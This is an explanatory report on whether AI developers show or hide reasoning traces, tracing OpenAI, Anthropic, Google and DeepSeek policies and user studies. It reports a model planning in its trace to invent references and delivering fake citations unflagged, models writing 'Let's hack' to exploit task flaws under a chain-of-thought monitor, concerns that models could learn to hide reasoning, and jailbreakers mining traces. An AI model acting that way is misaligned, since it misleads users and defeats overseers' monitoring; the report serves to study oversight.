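# Whether AI developers should show users a model's reasoning as models become more capable

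## What is being decided when a developer shows or hides a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. A trace reads much like a person's scratch work. The model restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes starts over. The company that runs the model has to decide who can read the trace. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would hide the trace of its o1 model from users and show them a summary instead. Five months later, in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic made the trace of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model visible to users and said it would reconsider that choice for future models.

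Models produce traces because writing them helps the models compute. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges in a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads that token on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, concludes that any long enough chain of serial steps must go through the trace, which then serves as working memory. Developers strengthen the habit with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and, in the simplest setup, leaving the trace ungraded.

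Reasoning before answering improves accuracy by a large margin. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Those two models differ in more than their reasoning, but Anthropic made a cleaner measurement on a single model. It found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens it could use for reasoning.

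Suppose a user asks a model for the chance of getting at least one six when rolling three dice. The invented texts below illustrate what a reader gets or loses when a developer shows or hides the model's reasoning.

| What the reader receives | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw trace (exactly as the model wrote it) | Each die gives a six with chance 1/6, so three dice give 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. No, that counts rolls with two sixes twice. Take the opposite case. No six on one die: 5/6. On three dice: 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 125/216. So the chance is 1 − 125/216 = 91/216, about 0.42. |
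| Reasoning summary | Worked out the chance of rolling no six on three dice and subtracted it from one. |
| Answer only | About 42%. |

The summary is accurate but leaves out the wrong turn. That doesn't matter in the dice example, but in other cases the missing part is what the reader most needed. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards) reproduces a request for a scientific paper on sugar with proper references. The trace included a plan to "invent credible scientific references from reputable journals". The finished paper had more than 20 citations, many of them to works that do not exist, and it gave no warning of this. A user who saw only the paper would have had to look up the citations to discover that many were invented.

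### Three decisions that people run together

People who discuss "showing the reasoning" often treat three choices as one: whether the model reasons in readable text at all, whether the developer keeps and reads that text, and whether anyone else is allowed to read it.

A developer can choose to publish or withhold a model's reasoning only while that reasoning is readable. Readability depends on how the developer builds and trains the model, and the developer can lose it without meaning to. More reinforcement learning on final answers could make the text drift away from legible English. Rewarding short or tidy traces could stop them from reflecting the computation behind the answer. Some researchers are also working on latent reasoning, where the model carries its intermediate results forward as lists of numbers instead of words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*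 (2025) lists changed rewards and latent reasoning among the ways readable reasoning might disappear.

Developers read traces in-house by running a monitor, an automated system (usually another language model) that flags suspicious traces. The developer can then block the response, replace the action with a safer one, or pass the case to a person. OpenAI ran such a monitor while training a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, and caught it exploiting flaws in its tasks. Models of this kind often state a plan to subvert a task so openly that the trace contains the words "Let's hack". In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI judged that reading traces can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. It has since applied the method to the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*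 (2026), a monitor checks the agents' reasoning after each session and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers.

A developer can monitor a model's reasoning without publishing it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer already has the text, and showing it to users gives the monitor no additional information. Publication can add readers, some of whom may notice things that the developer missed or did not want to look for.

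OpenAI argued in 2024 that hiding a model's reasoning trace helps keep it useful for monitoring. It said the model must have "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form" for monitoring to work, so the company could not train the trace to follow its content policies or to please users. Because an untrained trace might contain text that OpenAI did not want users to see, it hid the trace from users but kept the option of reading it. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. But monitoring doesn't require hiding the trace, since a developer could leave it untrained, publish it, and accept the complaints. Korbak and colleagues doubted that companies would do this. They thought visible traces might bring strong pressure to train them to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble, which could make them useless for monitoring. They also noted that users might spot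 and report problems, and they made no recommendation either way.

So the choices can be made separately, though publishing traces can affect training. A developer can also withhold every trace without running a monitor, and from outside, the product would look the same as one whose traces are monitored.

### Forms of disclosure and audiences

Besides showing all of a model's reasoning or none of it, a developer can summarize it or redact parts of it, and current products combine several of these options. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its raw reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Even when the raw reasoning was shown, if a classifier flagged a passage as harmful, Anthropic encrypted that passage and showed the user a short notice in its place.

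When a developer shows a summary of the reasoning, a second model usually writes it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current documentation for programmers, specifies that the reasoning model never receives the summary and that no display setting returns the raw trace, although customers pay for every token of that trace. Summaries can also be long. In the sample in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, its guide for programmers, a model answers in one line that the capital of France is Paris, while the summary takes several sentences and describes the model considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm.

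Encryption lets a developer hide a model's reasoning even when the customer's software has to store it. A model partway through a multi-step task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and the customer's software often stores the conversation. The developer therefore encrypts the trace before sending it, the software returns it unchanged with the next request, and the developer's server decrypts it. The customer holds the complete trace but cannot read any of it, which makes this the purest form of protected reasoning. The encrypted trace can accompany a summary or an empty field.

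In the omitted form, which is the default on Anthropic's newest models, the reasoning field is empty and the answer starts to arrive sooner. A programmer can switch the summary back on, so the omission is partly a convenience, and an empty field does not always mean that the developer is keeping the reasoning secret.

A developer also decides who sees the reasoning. The audience could be chat users, developers who pay to build products on a model, outside evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour, governments or the public. OpenAI treats the first two differently for gpt-oss, a family of models that others can run themselves. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that those who install the model can use the raw trace for analysis and safety research but should not show it to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the installer's instructions.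 On its hosted service, OpenAI says, an organisation may have to verify its identity to get even summaries from the latest models. Contracts may also affect access. In a June 2026 blog post, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna read Anthropic's documentation as granting full traces under an enterprise agreement, though that is one customer's reading.

A developer could show raw traces to evaluators and governments under a duty of confidence while giving customers summaries. It could give the public test results instead of text. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the trace can detect properties of the model's behaviour, and to publish the scores in system cards. A developer can't be selective in this way among ordinary users. If it shows raw traces to all of them, anyone who opens an account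 can read the traces, including rivals and people looking for ways around its safeguards.

### Anthropic's statement of February 2025

Anthropic chose the widest of these audiences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and published its reasons when it announced the model on 24 February 2025. The first of the three benefits it listed was trust, because users who can watch the model reason can more easily understand and check its answers, and may get better ones. In the system card, Anthropic added that users generally trust outputs more when they can see the reasoning. The extra trust helps only if users place it in correct answers, and Anthropic wrote that it hoped for "appropriate levels of trust".

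The next benefit was to alignment research, the study of how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic's researchers had used contradictions between what a model wrote in its trace and what it told the user to identify possible deception. They could do that with private traces too, so this is a reason to show traces only if researchers elsewhere can use them. The system card presents the visible trace as an opportunity for the research community to study why long reasoning helps and how honest it is. The last benefit was that the reasoning was interesting to read. Some of Anthropic's staff with backgrounds in mathematics and physics had found the way the model explored many angles of a hard problem and double-checked its work eerily like their own thinking.

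Anthropic also described several downsides. The mildest was tone. The company had not applied its usual character training to the trace, because it wanted the model to have "maximum leeway" in reaching an answer, so users would see a colder voice and some wrong or half-baked ideas. A more serious downside concerned faithfulness, the degree to which a trace states the factors that produced the answer. Anthropic's results up to then suggested that models very often act on factors they never mention in the trace, so the company concluded that it could not base strong claims about a model's safety on reading the trace. This also weakens the first benefit, since a user who checks an answer against an incomplete trace can't check the factors it omits.

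The next concerns were about safety and security. People trying to jailbreak a model, or talk it past its safeguards, might use the reasoning trace to work out better strategies. In the system card, Anthropic called the evidence for this at the time anecdotal, but added that a visible trace gives an attacker more information per query and might make attacks easier to develop. Anthropic introduced the other concern with the words "much more speculatively", which it used for no other item on the list. The concern was that if models learn during training that their reasoning will be displayed, they might have an incentive to reason in less predictable ways or deliberately hide some of their reasoning. Showing a trace to a user does not by itself change the model that wrote it, so any such effect would have to come through training.

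Anthropic expected "these latter concerns" to become particularly acute for more capable versions of Claude, which "would pose more of a risk if misaligned", that is, if they pursued aims that nobody intended. This reasoning best fits the worry about hidden thoughts, because they matter little in a weak model but may deprive the developer of its best warning about a strong one. Anthropic did not explain why jailbreaks would also become a greater concern, but its test results provide a reason. In trials on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, participants with access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further than those without it, but every attempt still contained failures that ruled out success. A jailbreak of that model would therefore have given an attacker little help. Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards,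 and tricks learned from a visible trace would be more useful against such a model.

Anthropic called the visible trace a "research preview", which suggests it was provisional. In a footnote, the company also suggested a "middle way" for later models. It would train a model always to be truthful when asked about its reasoning, but not to reveal that reasoning by default, and would perhaps let it refuse some requests. Users would then get the model's answers about its reasoning instead of the trace. Much of a trace's value to a suspicious reader comes from not having to rely on the model's own account, and the proposal gives that up unless the honesty training works very well.

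In the statement, Anthropic committed to weighing the question again but said little about how. It named no level of capability, test result or incident that would change its decision; the system card mentions only ongoing research, user feedback and evolving best practices. Anthropic described downsides that grow with capability but did not address whether the benefits grow too, although a stronger model's answers are harder to check without its reasoning. It did not list copying among the downsides, even though OpenAI had already cited competitive advantage. A year later, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, listed the use of reasoning traces to train rival models among the most urgent forms of copying. The announcement considered only full display to users, so it left open whether a summary would preserve enough for a user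 to catch a mistake, whether evaluators with raw access could make up for what everyone else would lose, and whether display itself changes what a model writes or only makes its developer more likely to train the trace.

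## What have developers shown so far, and what reasons did they give?

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered summaries of their hosted models' reasoning and generally withheld the raw text. OpenAI at first showed programmers none of the reasoning and later added summaries, while Anthropic at first showed them nearly all of it and later cut back. On the same day in May 2025, Google added summaries to one product and removed raw traces from another. The reasoning of open models, which anyone can download and run, stayed readable throughout.

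### OpenAI and o1, September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning trace. Programmers who used OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, did not receive even the summary, although they paid for every reasoning token, according to Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. The charges could be large, since OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that suited the new models (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

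In deciding to hide o1's reasoning trace from users, OpenAI considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It elaborated only on its wish to monitor an untrained trace. Its argument depended on the trace being faithful and legible, and it said only that it might in future wish to watch for signs that a model was manipulating a user. OpenAI admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and it tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. It also published o1-preview's reasoning on a few problems that OpenAI had picked, including a crossword and a chemistry calculation.

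Developers objected at once. Willison, who builds software on language models, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He called the policy "a big step backwards" because he could run a complex prompt without being able to see how the model had handled it. Two days after the release, Solmaz (2024) wrote that OpenAI had only business reasons for hiding the text. Solmaz left out the monitoring argument, though monitoring did not require OpenAI to hide the text.

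Hiding the trace also meant policing what users asked, because a model may repeat its trace when a user asks for it. Solmaz complained that OpenAI threatened to remove people's access if they tried to make o1 reveal its "inner monologue". Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, also reported that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to jailbreak o1 into revealing the full text. Jackson does not report that OpenAI carried out any of these threats.

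Keeping the reasoning secret also caused a technical problem. In OpenAI's older programming interface, the customer's software sends the conversation so far with each new request. Because the software never receives the reasoning, it can't send it back, and the model has to go on without it. OpenAI promoted a newer interface, the Responses API, as faster, more flexible and easier to use. Goedecke, a developer, didn't object in principle to OpenAI keeping the reasoning secret, but he thought it was underhanded to present the new interface as an improvement when he saw it as a way around a problem the secrecy had created.

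### DeepSeek R1 and the replies to it, early 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose trace users could read in full. R1 was also an open model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who runs R1 on their own machine has access to every token it generates, so DeepSeek could hide the reasoning only on its own website and API. *Reasoning in High Gear* listed R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as competitors that let users read their reasoning tokens, while OpenAI charged for the reasoning tokens of its new o3-mini but hid them.

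Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly credited R1 with changing the company's mind. When a user asked in a Reddit question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would show all the thinking tokens, Altman promised a more helpful and detailed version soon and added "credit to r1 for updating us", according to the blog of VIVE, a headset maker. According to Zvi's *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, the obstacle to showing everything was distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Jackson quotes Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, as saying that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". Weil also accepted that at least some heavy users wanted the full text, and said the company would look for a balance.

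In early February OpenAI began showing o3-mini users a longer summary of the model's reasoning. It produced the summary by simplifying the raw trace, removing anything unsafe and translating the result into the user's language. A company representative told Jackson that the raw trace stayed hidden because "it's hard to understand". Some users told OpenAI they were disappointed to get another summary. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* collected several of these replies, although its writer much preferred the new display to the old one.

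Competition from R1 therefore led OpenAI to show users more detail and to give different reasons. The monitoring argument had taken up most of its explanation in September, but in February its representatives talked about readability and copying. They did not rely on the monitoring argument, though OpenAI had not withdrawn it. Jackson also reports that OpenAI had described its earlier summaries as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. That explanation is hard to follow, since the model has to write the trace anyway and summarizing it adds a step.

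Later that month Anthropic went further than OpenAI had and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw trace. It cited trust, alignment research and general interest, and did not mention R1 in its announcement, so any influence from DeepSeek is a guess. Programmers got the raw text too. The model's documentation explained how to handle passages that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged and encrypted, and suggested a sentence customers could show their own users when this happened. Anthropic had no objection to those users reading the rest, so a person using another company's product built on Claude could see almost everything the model had written.

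### Google and Anthropic turn to summaries, May 2025

Until May 2025, developers could read the raw reasoning of Gemini models in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models and prompts. Google replaced the raw text with summaries on the opening day of I/O, its annual developer conference. Google's *Gemini API I/O updates* presented the summaries as a new API feature that would help developers "understand and debug model responses". Its only sentence about AI Studio said that Google had "updated" the raw text there. Another Google announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, described the new format, which had headings, key details and notes on the model's use of tools. Neither announcement explained why developers could no longer see the raw text.

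Developers complained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's forum whose opening post drew 107 likes. Most said they had used the traces to find out where a model had misread a prompt. One explained that he could see from the raw reasoning when a long stretch of earlier work had gone wrong, and cut it out before continuing. He also objected that nobody could check the number of tokens on a bill without seeing them. Another had found the trace more candid than the answer, because it included flaws in his work that the answer omitted. One user cancelled a subscription, and another said that R1 was now worth more to him than Gemini. People who join a thread with that title are unlikely to be typical customers, so the complaints are evidence that some developers depended on the traces, but not of how many did.

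A Google employee answered that the company was "keen to understand" what people used raw thoughts for, which further annoyed several of them. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, replied at greater length. He pointed out that the API had returned no raw thoughts for months, so the summaries were a gain for programmers using it. He argued that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app and that summaries made a better product there. He also assured developers that the model still reasoned with its full thoughts and that the summary was written afterwards and did not affect performance.

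Kilpatrick largely agreed with his critics about AI Studio. He wrote in *Massive Regression* that Google had kept raw thoughts in AI Studio for developers when it removed them from the API, and that bringing them back was "something we can explore". He could imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement of all AI systems as models did more of their work while reasoning. He did not explain why Google had removed them from the API, or what had changed to make it remove them from AI Studio too. Google still provides summaries. In documentation whose examples use the 2026 model Gemini 3.8 Flash, it tells programmers that the "includeThoughts" setting gives them a summary of the raw thoughts.

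Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in the same week as the conference. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had promised "transparency" into the model's step-by-step thought. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for both generations, changed this to "varying levels of transparency". At first, Anthropic said it was condensing only the longer Claude 4 thought processes, a small minority, and showing the rest in full. By the end of November 2026, it was telling API customers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought".

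### An open model from OpenAI

OpenAI released raw traces in August 2025 with its open gpt-oss models. People who install gpt-oss need the trace for research, and also because the model can call tools in the middle of its reasoning and the software around it has to respond. For chat products, OpenAI advised installers to put a summarizer model between the trace and the user to block harmful content, as it does itself, but it has no technical means of stopping them from showing the raw text. It also said that its hosted models would not return raw traces through the API "for the time being".

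### Claude's settings at the end of 2026

Anthropic later changed what it shows model by model. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, API customers get a summary of the reasoning by default. Its first few lines are more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic describes as particularly helpful for people working on prompts. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed those detailed lines and summarizes from the first token. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 also return an empty reasoning field by default, as does every Claude 5 model now, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

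Some Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls, for example that they have found the cause of a bug and are about to edit a file. The model writes these notes for the person watching, and they are separate from its reasoning. A newer "updates" setting, still in testing, shows the customer a summary of each note and keeps the reasoning hidden.

Anthropic also tries to stop users from getting a model's reasoning by asking for it, as o1's users tried to do in 2024. OpenAI threatened the users who asked, whereas Anthropic's system refuses the request. Anthropic's documentation dated 25 November 2026 names six models, from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, that might refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer. The API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction". With some models, Anthropic also prevents customers from reusing the encrypted copies in an unconnected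 account.

| Date | Model | What users see | What API customers get | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini | Summary | Neither trace nor summary | Monitoring an untrained trace; user experience; competitive advantage |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Raw trace | Raw trace, and the model itself | No withholding to justify |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini, after its update | Longer summary, filtered and translated | No raw trace | Raw text is hard to understand; distillation |
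| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw trace, with flagged passages encrypted | The same | Trust, alignment research, interest |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Summary, replacing raw text in AI Studio | Summary, where there had been nothing | Easier to understand and debug; few app users read raw thoughts |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 models | At first most traces in full, with longer ones summarized | Summary | Preventing misuse |
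| Aug 2025 | OpenAI gpt-oss | Up to the installer; OpenAI advises a summary | Raw trace for anyone who runs the model | Research and tool use; harmful or private content kept from end users |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Claude 5 models | In products built on the API, a summary or nothing | Empty field, or a summary on request | Faster start to the answer; preventing misuse |

### What explains the narrowing?

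Programmers using OpenAI's and Google's APIs have more to read about a model's reasoning than they did at the start of 2025. But users have lost access to the raw reasoning text from hosted models, which Anthropic once gave to every customer and Google gave to anyone using AI Studio. The companies could have added summaries without removing the raw text, so a good explanation has to cover why they removed it as well as why they made summaries the default.

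Readability and speed explain why developers hide raw reasoning by default, but not why they refuse it to users who want it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't understand raw traces, and that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. A company might reasonably show such users a summary. But the developers on Google's forum could read the traces and said so, and one suggested a switch for showing them. Anthropic says it leaves the reasoning field empty so that the answer can start sooner, but that is no reason to refuse the text to a customer who is willing to wait.

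Fear of copying explains the missing option much better. A rival needs only an ordinary customer account to collect raw traces, so any option that showed them to developers would also expose them to rivals. OpenAI has given this reason publicly, first citing "competitive advantage" and then, through Weil, distillation. That Google had the same reason is only an inference. One forum user suggested that the company wanted to stop competitors from training on Gemini's traces, and Kambhampati made a similar point about hidden reasoning in general, but Kilpatrick did not mention copying in his long reply. Kambhampati also offered what he called a cynical explanation for o1, that OpenAI had realized people would notice how incoherent its traces were. Nobody has produced evidence for that, and it would not explain why Google withdrew traces that its users liked.

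Anthropic's reason is the hardest to interpret, because the company says in its current documentation that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse" but does not define misuse there. Misuse could mean rivals training on traces, attackers studying them to find ways around safeguards, or users searching them for dangerous information. The last is the least convincing reason for hiding whole traces, because Anthropic had already encrypted only the harmful passages in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and shown the rest. It may have found that its classifiers missed too much, but it does not say so in the documentation.

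The gpt-oss release helps separate some of these motives. OpenAI gives gpt-oss away, so it can hardly be worried about distillation, yet it still asked developers and researchers not to show the raw trace to end users. Its concern about harmful content therefore doesn't depend on competition. But OpenAI did let developers and researchers see the trace, so that concern can't by itself explain why it withholds raw traces from developers who pay for its hosted models. Competition probably explains much of the difference. Capability may explain some of it, since a trace from a stronger hosted model could be more useful to an attacker.

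Anthropic had also stressed capability in February 2025, when it warned that some risks of visible reasoning would grow with later models. The order of events fits that warning, but it fits the other explanations equally well, because stronger models are also more attractive to copy and tend to write longer traces. Anthropic now applies the same rule to Haiku, its smallest line, as to Mythos, rather than leaving raw traces visible on its weaker models. This is only weak evidence against capability as the motive, because even the current Haiku models came out well after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may be more capable than it was.

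Developers still have not explained some changes. Google has given reasons for its summaries but not for removing raw thoughts, first from the API and then from AI Studio. Anthropic had promised to weigh the pros and cons of showing reasoning, and it later went from showing most Claude 4 traces in full to showing none. Customers can see the result in the display settings, but Anthropic's current documentation gives no date or specific reason for the change and does not identify which of the risks it listed in 2025 came to outweigh the benefits.

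## What do users and the public gain from reading a model's reasoning?

Anthropic's first reason for showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was to help users trust the model to an appropriate degree. Researchers have since tested this by giving people a model's answers with and without reasoning. To make sense of their results, readers need to distinguish trust from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. Visible reasoning may make people feel more trusting without benefiting them. It builds warranted trust if it helps them accept more of a model's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones.

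### Do people judge answers better when they can read the reasoning?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. The researchers gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, so participants had to rely on whatever text came with the answer. DeepSeek's R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Each group of 25 saw the answers in a different form, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

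| What readers saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the raw trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This result is more favourable to traces than the abstract, which concludes that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Trace readers still accepted over half of the wrong answers. Each percentage in the two middle columns rests on only about 100 judgements, so small differences may be chance. The group that accepted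 the fewest wrong answers read arguments for and against each answer, which another model wrote afterwards. A developer could offer such arguments without showing any of the original reasoning.

In a larger study, *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to answer ten LSAT-style questions, modelled on the American law-school admission test. Everyone had help from a chatbot that was right on five of the ten. People who saw a summary of its reasoning trusted it more than people who saw only its answers (3.83 versus 3.61 on a five-point scale), but they answered no more questions correctly (6.11 versus 6.18). Both groups used GPT-5, so the summary probably caused the extra trust.

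People who saw full traces did worse, solving 5.46 questions on average. They thought they had solved nearly eight, about as many as the other groups did, so they overestimated themselves the most. Two other differences could also have lowered this group's scores. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so Fernandes and colleagues had to use a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They also put the final answer behind a button so that people would think about the trace first.

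Reading a model's reasoning can also lead people to give less weight to information that they have and the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. They saw each candidate's scores for education and experience, made a decision, read the AI's recommendation and then decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted most towards the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

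Once people had the extra score, those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% of the time for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw longer reasoning. The score improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points when they saw the longer version. Part of that gap may come from the first half, where reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate because the AI's judgments were better than theirs. Even so, reasoning made people more likely to agree with a model that they knew was missing the most important fact. They read a tidied version of Gemini's reasoning, so this is evidence about summaries more than about raw traces.

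There is therefore only weak evidence that seeing a model's reasoning helps ordinary users judge when to trust it. The one study that found better judgement with a raw trace was the smallest of the three. In the other two, people trusted or followed the model more without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Can readers find the mistake if they look for it?

Most users probably skim a model's reasoning, though a careful reader might get more from it. In several studies, researchers planted mistakes in reasoning and checked whether people noticed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of the passages that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that skipped a critical step. They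 also flagged 15.5% of the passages that had no error. A confident tone made people less likely to report a mistake.

Tone also mattered in a study of factual questions. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers with sound or flawed reasoning. In one example, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its reasoning placed the city in California. Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A closing sentence about how sure the model was had a larger effect. Participants accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt, although the researchers had attached both kinds of sentence to sound and flawed reasoning alike.

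Readers are much better at finding errors in reasoning when it is set out in short, plain steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of setting out a solution, each about four steps long. When the steps followed one another without an explicit plan, the 50 participants located 95.5% of the planted errors. When the solution opened with a plan, they located 57.1% and raised more than twice as many false alarms, yet slightly more of them chose the planned version as their favourite. Each person checked only one problem in this part of the study, so the percentages are rough.

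Layout can also help people check a model's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in interactive forms. People using a diagram of the steps judged 85.6% of solutions correctly and took 58 seconds per problem, while those reading plain text judged 73.5% correctly and took 65 seconds. Nine in ten solutions in the researchers' collection contained a planted error, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users do.

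Raw traces from a reasoning model are usually much longer than four steps, and people find them hard to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared R1's raw traces with summaries of under 100 words and with explanations written afterwards, and readers rated the raw traces the least interpretable. Busy professionals may not read them at all. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the researchers did not show doctors the traces, mainly because they were too long to read before seeing a patient. The researchers also doubted that traces would improve diagnoses, because the confidence the model expressed in its reasoning was unrelated to whether it was right. They did not test this by giving doctors the traces.

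Rewriting a model's reasoning can make it more pleasant to read without making it easier to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that people considered a version rewritten for users more useful but judged answers no more accurately with it. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that in conversations about personal problems, displayed "thinking" that researchers had designed to sound supportive or expert affected how empathetic and trustworthy a chatbot seemed. A company could design its reasoning display the same way, and users might like the product more without learning anything about its answers.

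### What do people who build with models use traces for?

People who build software on a model are better placed to use its reasoning than people who just ask it questions. They run similar requests many times, know roughly what should happen, and can change the prompt. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) compares a reasoning trace to a flame graph, a chart that shows programmers where a program spends its time. The chart is occasionally vital to the person tuning the program but mostly useless to everyone else.

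Suppose a program asks a model to pick out overdue invoices, and the model misses some. The builder can tell from the answer that something went wrong, but not why. The trace might show that the model read 03/04 as 3 April when the company meant 4 March, and the builder can then add a line about date formats to the prompt. Developers on Google's forum described using Gemini's traces this way before Google removed them. Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues said something similar about factual answers, and one liked being able to see "where the bad information was coming from". These are reports from users, and none of the studies above measured how much time traces save in fixing prompts.

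Reading a model's reasoning may be more valuable when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps such as editing files or running commands. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that reading it can let a customer stop the agent before it does something destructive. He gives no example of a customer doing this, but OpenAI's experience with monitoring makes the idea plausible.

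To stop an agent in time, though, someone or something has to read the trace before the agent acts. People can't watch a fast agent all day, so a customer would probably need an automated monitor like OpenAI's. OpenAI or Anthropic could run such a monitor on the customer's behalf and keep the trace private, but the customer knows things the developer doesn't, such as which database is a test copy and which holds real orders. A customer can prevent some of the same accidents without seeing the reasoning by requiring approval before any deletion or payment, so the trace adds most when no single action looks dangerous by itself.

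Customers who pay for hidden reasoning tokens also want traces so that they can check their bills. With the raw text, they could count the tokens, compare the total with the invoice, and see whether the model had used them for useful work or for repeating itself. They couldn't check the count from a summary, because its length reveals little about the length of the original. An independent auditor with access to the developer's records could do the same check, so honest billing requires that somebody outside the company can see the traces, but not necessarily every customer.

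### What has the public learned from visible traces?

In February 2025, people asked Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. TechCrunch (2025) reported that users who had switched on "Think" mode, which displayed the model's reasoning, found a mention there of an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch got the same result once. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, then confirmed that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's message. He told users that the employee had not asked for approval and that xAI had reversed the change once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

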